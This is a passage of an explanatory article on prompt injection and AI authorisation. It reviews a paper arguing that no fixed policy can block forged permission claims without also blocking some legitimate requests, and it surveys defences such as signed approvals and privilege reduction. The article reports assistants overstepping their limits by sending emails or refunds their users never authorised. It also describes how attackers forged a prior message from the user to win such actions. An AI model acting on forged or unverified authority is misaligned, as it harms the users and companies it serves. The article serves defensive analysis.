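| Subject | Whose data or interests are involved? | The company, because it would pay |
| Information type | What action or data does the request concern? | A travel refund of €640 |
| Transmission principle | Under what authority may it happen? | The department head's approval |

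An attacker can make the refund look proper by supplying a false value for one of these. He might claim an approval that doesn't exist, or use the real consultant's name with a different bank account.

An assistant that gets all five right still has to judge whether acting would be legitimate. The email might add that the consultant can't take on the next job until the money arrives. That is a reason to hurry if true, but an attacker could easily invent it.

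### Two emails that differ in one clause

To test existing defences, the researchers had a language model write 4,200 pairs of business emails. One email in each pair included a clause claiming that the user's assistant already had permission to reply. The clause in the other email only invited a reply, for instance by mentioning that an automated confirmation would be fine.

Two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard classifier then scored all 8,400 emails. The researchers measured their performance by AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen email with the false claim than to a randomly chosen one without it. A perfect classifier has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The first version had an AUROC of 0.43, and the second had 0.59.

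This test was hard for classifiers because it left out both the phrases they learn to detect and what the user had asked for. The low scores still support the paper's main point, since an email by itself doesn't show whether its recipient gave permission.

The researchers also gave the emails to two assistants, one running on Llama 3.3 70B and the other on SecAlign-70B, which is the same model with extra training to resist planted instructions. In some tests the user asked only for something like a summary, and in others the user authorised replies. The table shows how often each model sent an email.

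| User's request | Email | Llama 3.3 70B | SecAlign-70B | Correct rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary only | Neutral | 49.8% | 85.1% | 0% |
| Summary only | Claims permission | 54.0% | 88.2% | 0% |
| Replies allowed | Neutral | 97.3% | 99.7% | About 100% |
| Replies allowed | Claims permission | 97.7% | 99.8% | About 100% |

SecAlign, the model with security training, did much worse than its base version when the user had asked only for a summary. The email's false claim of permission explains little of this, because it raised the rate of unauthorized replies by only three or four percentage points for either model. Both often replied without permission even when the email didn't claim any. The system prompt may have contributed, since it told the assistant to send appropriate replies directly rather than draft them or ask first. The researchers can only guess why SecAlign did worse, and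 comparing one model with its base version doesn't show that security training generally has this effect.

In another test, the assistants had to summarise emails containing 4,300 attacks from the LLMail-Inject contest and warn the user about anything suspicious. Neither assistant sent any mail, but Llama flagged 89.8% of the attacks and SecAlign only 54.6%. Priya would want the warning too, because the same attacker might write to a colleague next.

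### Forging the user's own permission

Newer models handle the fixed emails much better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent an unauthorised reply in 0.67% of the 150 scenarios the researchers picked for their next test. They then had a second copy of the model rewrite the emails, using feedback from a judge model after each failed attempt. The second copy had up to three separate series of attempts per scenario, with at most 15 emails in each.

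These attacks succeeded in 96.7% of the scenarios, and the first rewritten email was enough in 61.4% of cases. The most common method was to forge an earlier message from the user and quote it below the new email, as in an ordinary thread. In one scenario, the assistant first refused to act on a claim that a colleague had cleared it to reply. When a forged message from its user seemed to give permission, it offered to reply. Two more revisions made the forged permission closely match the requested action, and the assistant sent the reply.

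Unlike this attacker, a real one wouldn't normally have a judge's feedback or the assistant's system prompt. But a real attacker might be able to practise on one model and attack another. The best emails written against Claude also succeeded, unchanged, against GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of cases, GPT-5.2 in 89.3% and Gemini 3 Pro in 92.6%.

The assistant in this test could send email but couldn't search the mailbox. Priya's assistant could look for the quoted message in her Sent folder, and not finding it would be a good reason not to act. The paper doesn't test how much this check would help. The check wouldn't settle a claim that Priya had agreed to something by phone.

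The researchers also tried attacks that argued only that replying was the right thing to do, without falsely claiming permission. One successful email stressed that the user was busy all day, supplied a finished reply, and described this as something an assistant should just handle. Such attacks rarely worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6. They succeeded in 79.0% of cases against GPT-5.2, but the researchers treat that figure with caution because the attacking model sometimes invented permission, which was against the rules.

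### Permission that spreads

An assistant can also misjudge its authority when nobody is trying to deceive it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 100 scenarios in which a colleague forwards an outsider's email and asks for two things. The user has authorised the first, such as updating a task list, but not the second, writing to the outsider. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote to the outsider in 6% of the scenarios, compared with 34% for GPT-5.4 and 65% for GPT-5.2.

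When the user added that messages to outsiders needed her approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. Priya could give her assistant the same instruction in one sentence, and it would be worth doing.

Examples of past permitted requests help too, though less reliably. In 300 other scenarios, the user let the assistant handle certain requests from a colleague, who later asked for something outside that permission. When three recent models had seen no earlier requests, they carried out the new one 30% to 36% of the time. After they had seen one to ten permitted requests, the rate fell to 7.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only to about 24% for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4.

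Some of these cases are debatable. In one, a project manager lets the assistant create tasks and change their status when a colleague asks, and the colleague then asks it to mark a task as high priority. The researchers count it as a violation if the assistant does this without asking the manager, though many managers wouldn't mind. They acknowledge that reasonable people disagree about such norms.

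### The impossibility argument

From these failures, the researchers argue that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this kind without also blocking some legitimate requests. The main text makes the case informally, and an appendix proves a narrower version. Applied to the refund, the proof works like this:

1. The assistant has to decide using what it can see, including the email, its records and the results of any checks.
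2. In one possible situation, the department head approved the refund. In another, she didn't, and an attacker wrote the same email.
3. If everything the assistant can see is the same in both, it can't tell which situation it is in.
4. It must therefore pass the request on with the same probability, *p*, in both.
5. It helps the attacker with probability *p* and blocks the genuine refund with probability 1 − *p*.

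When a planted refund request looks the same as a genuine one, the probability of carrying out the planted request and the probability of refusing the genuine one add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50% or more. An assistant that always refuses will never help the attacker, but it will also block every genuine refund that looks the same.

The argument is correct, but its conclusion depends on the third step. According to the appendix, the theorem doesn't prove that such a pair of situations exists in every deployment, and a reliable check can remove the ambiguity. The paper's title, which includes "may", is therefore more cautious than the word "impossibility" suggests.

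The proof applies to people as well as language models. Priya couldn't tell a true claim of approval from a false one either if she had only the email. Companies have always had this problem with invoices and letters, and they manage it by checking the claims that matter most.

How often the assistant is wrong depends on how many requests are fraudulent, so the 50% doesn't mean that half of its decisions will be wrong either. If one in 1,000 such refund requests is fraudulent, an assistant that passes them all on will be wrong once in 1,000 times. Whether that is acceptable depends on the cost of a mistake. If a reliable check takes €5 of someone's time and each fraud costs €640, checking every request pays for itself when more than one in 128 is fraudulent. For a meeting confirmation, where a mistake might cost €20, more than one in four would have to be fraudulent. But fraudsters may notice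 which requests go through unchecked and send more of them, so the company can't treat the fraud rate as fixed.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian answer the suggestion of more checks by arguing that attackers can invent endless stories, while each check covers only some of them. This is less convincing for a refund, because the company only has to check whether the department head has approved that payment in the finance system. An attacker can't put an approval there by inventing a better story. If the department head approves a refund in person, it will have to wait until she records the approval, so it will be delayed but not lost.

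The argument is stronger for the open-ended requests that also cause trouble for CaMeL and FIDES, because the company can't know beforehand which claims it will have to check.

### Ways to check, and what they cost

Nobody appears to have published a direct rebuttal of the paper, but other work from 2026 helps show how far its argument reaches.

A signed approval would settle part of the refund question. The department head's software could attach a cryptographic signature that an attacker can't forge without her key. The signature should cover the amount and the bank account, or an attacker could reuse it for a different payment. Even then, it proves only who signed. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) notes that an assistant may quote a real document correctly and still be wrong to treat it as consent. *ARGUS* (2026) describes a system that checks whether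 the evidence an agent has read supports its action. The paper reports that a forged invoice can defeat this check when it is the only evidence available, and recommends adding signed records, checks on who issued a document, and comparisons with other records.

The system in *Agentic AI Defense* (2026) uses trust labels, as FIDES does, but signs them so an attacker can't forge them. It blocks any critical action that depends on untrusted text unless an audited step has first marked the text as trusted. This protects the company from a false refund claim, but someone still has to decide which claims to mark as trusted.

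Asking the user works only if she knows the answer. Priya can say whether she promised someone the drawings, but she may not know whether her department head approved a refund, so the assistant should ask the department head instead. Each question also adds to the approval fatigue that makes people careless.

How specific an approval is also matters. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives an example in which a user approves a reply, but the software treats this as permission to send any one message. A planted instruction then makes the assistant send private data instead of the reply. Approving the exact message prevents this, although an attacker who can see the precise timing might still learn whether the private data matches the approved reply.

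Dongol also shows what a company can guarantee without judging whether a request is legitimate. He compares an agent with an imaginary version that follows the same plan but never obeys outside text. The real agent is secure if attackers can learn nothing more from it than from the imaginary one. Suppose Priya lets her assistant send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. A planted instruction to send the calendar reveals nothing that a genuine request wouldn't, so it doesn't count as a leak, but an instruction to send a password-reset code does because a meeting request wouldn't reveal the code.

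He proves, with software that checks each step, that an agent meets this standard if it permanently loses every tool a planted instruction could use as soon as it first reads outside text. The proof assumes that each planted instruction triggers a single tool call and that secrets don't affect when the model follows planted instructions. This guarantee would make Priya's assistant much less useful, because it couldn't reply to an email after reading it. The proof also covers only leaks, so it doesn't rule out a fraudulent refund that reveals no data.

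*Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a less drastic restriction that forbids only the combinations of actions an agent would need to steal data. In the paper's tests, no data theft succeeded on AgentDojo or in 544 cases from InjecAgent, another benchmark, but the agent's task completion rate fell by 8.6 percentage points. This restriction also prevents theft without requiring a judgement about who has authorised what.

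Automated checks that look for the influence of outside text can block a lot of legitimate work. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send money to Alice. If the agent has to look up Alice's account number, outside information shapes the payment even though the user authorised it. In 24 matched cases, the researchers moved one such detail from the user's request to a legitimate tool result. The action stayed the same, but its score on the measure they studied became more like that of an attack in every case. On average, this harmless change affected the score more than replacing the action with an unauthorised one.

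Complete defences had similar problems. One, AttriGuard, blocked 47.1% of authorised actions and 36.3% of unauthorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Another reduced the attack success rate from 16% to zero, but also reduced the share of tasks completed from 60% to 28%. The 24 cases were built to expose this weakness, so they don't show how often it would affect real work.

Access control, the rules about who may do what, solves only part of the refund problem. A rule can let the assistant forward refunds that the department head has approved, but the assistant still has to find out whether she approved this one. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) comes close to treating the whole problem as access control, as these results might suggest, and describes protection against injection and control of authority as the same problem seen from two directions.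 *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) argues that they are separate problems and that solving one leaves the other, a view the refund example supports.

### Why the NCSC rejects the comparison with SQL injection

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also doubts that anyone will fully solve prompt injection, but for a different reason. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the centre, warns that comparing the two is dangerous because it suggests a similar fix exists. Language models have no built-in boundary between instructions and data, and he thinks training and markers can only approximate one.

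He calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy" because he thinks it can't be fixed, unlike an ordinary confused deputy. His argument would no longer apply if someone built a model that reliably separated instructions from data. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's argument still would, because the claim that the department head approved a refund is data and may be false.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) tries to prove something close to the NCSC's position. It argues that a model can't perfectly recover where text came from if trusted and untrusted text can produce the same internal numbers. They clearly can when the model first converts words into numbers, since "send" gets the same numbers whoever wrote it. For the later layers, where the model uses the surrounding text, the paper assumes this overlap without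 proving it. The result also doesn't apply when software outside the model decides which actions to allow.

The NCSC's advice is to make attacks less likely and limit the harm they can do. David C favours a rule that when a model reads text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. After reading the consultant's email, Priya's assistant could do only what the consultant may do, which doesn't include approving refunds. If the department head had sent the email, the assistant could do more, but it would first have to be sure that she really sent it. David C also advises companies to log failed tool calls, because attackers usually need several tries, and to distrust products that claim to stop prompt injection altogether. If a company can't accept the remaining risk, he suggests the task may not suit a language model.

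OpenAI also admitted in December 2025, when writing about its AI browser Atlas, that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and compared it to scams and social engineering (Fortune, 2025). According to OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), the company uses automated attackers trained by reinforcement learning to find weaknesses so that it can fix them before criminals exploit them. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it's had to protect its Atlas AI browser* reports that OpenAI is optimistic that responding quickly to new attacks can keep reducing the risk.

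*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that frontier models still fall for injection attacks developed by a group of cooperating agents. The paper argues for testing with harmless planted instructions, since a model may refuse a harmful one only because it recognises the harm. This matters for office mail, where an unauthorised confirmation or refund can look routine.

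The Decoder objects to OpenAI's comparison with scams because people can learn to recognise scams, while only the developer can fix the model. The comparison fits a forged approval, which would fool a person and an assistant for the same reason. But the objection about responsibility is fair, because Priya can learn to phone her department head before passing on a refund, while only the vendor can give her assistant a reliable way to look up the approval.
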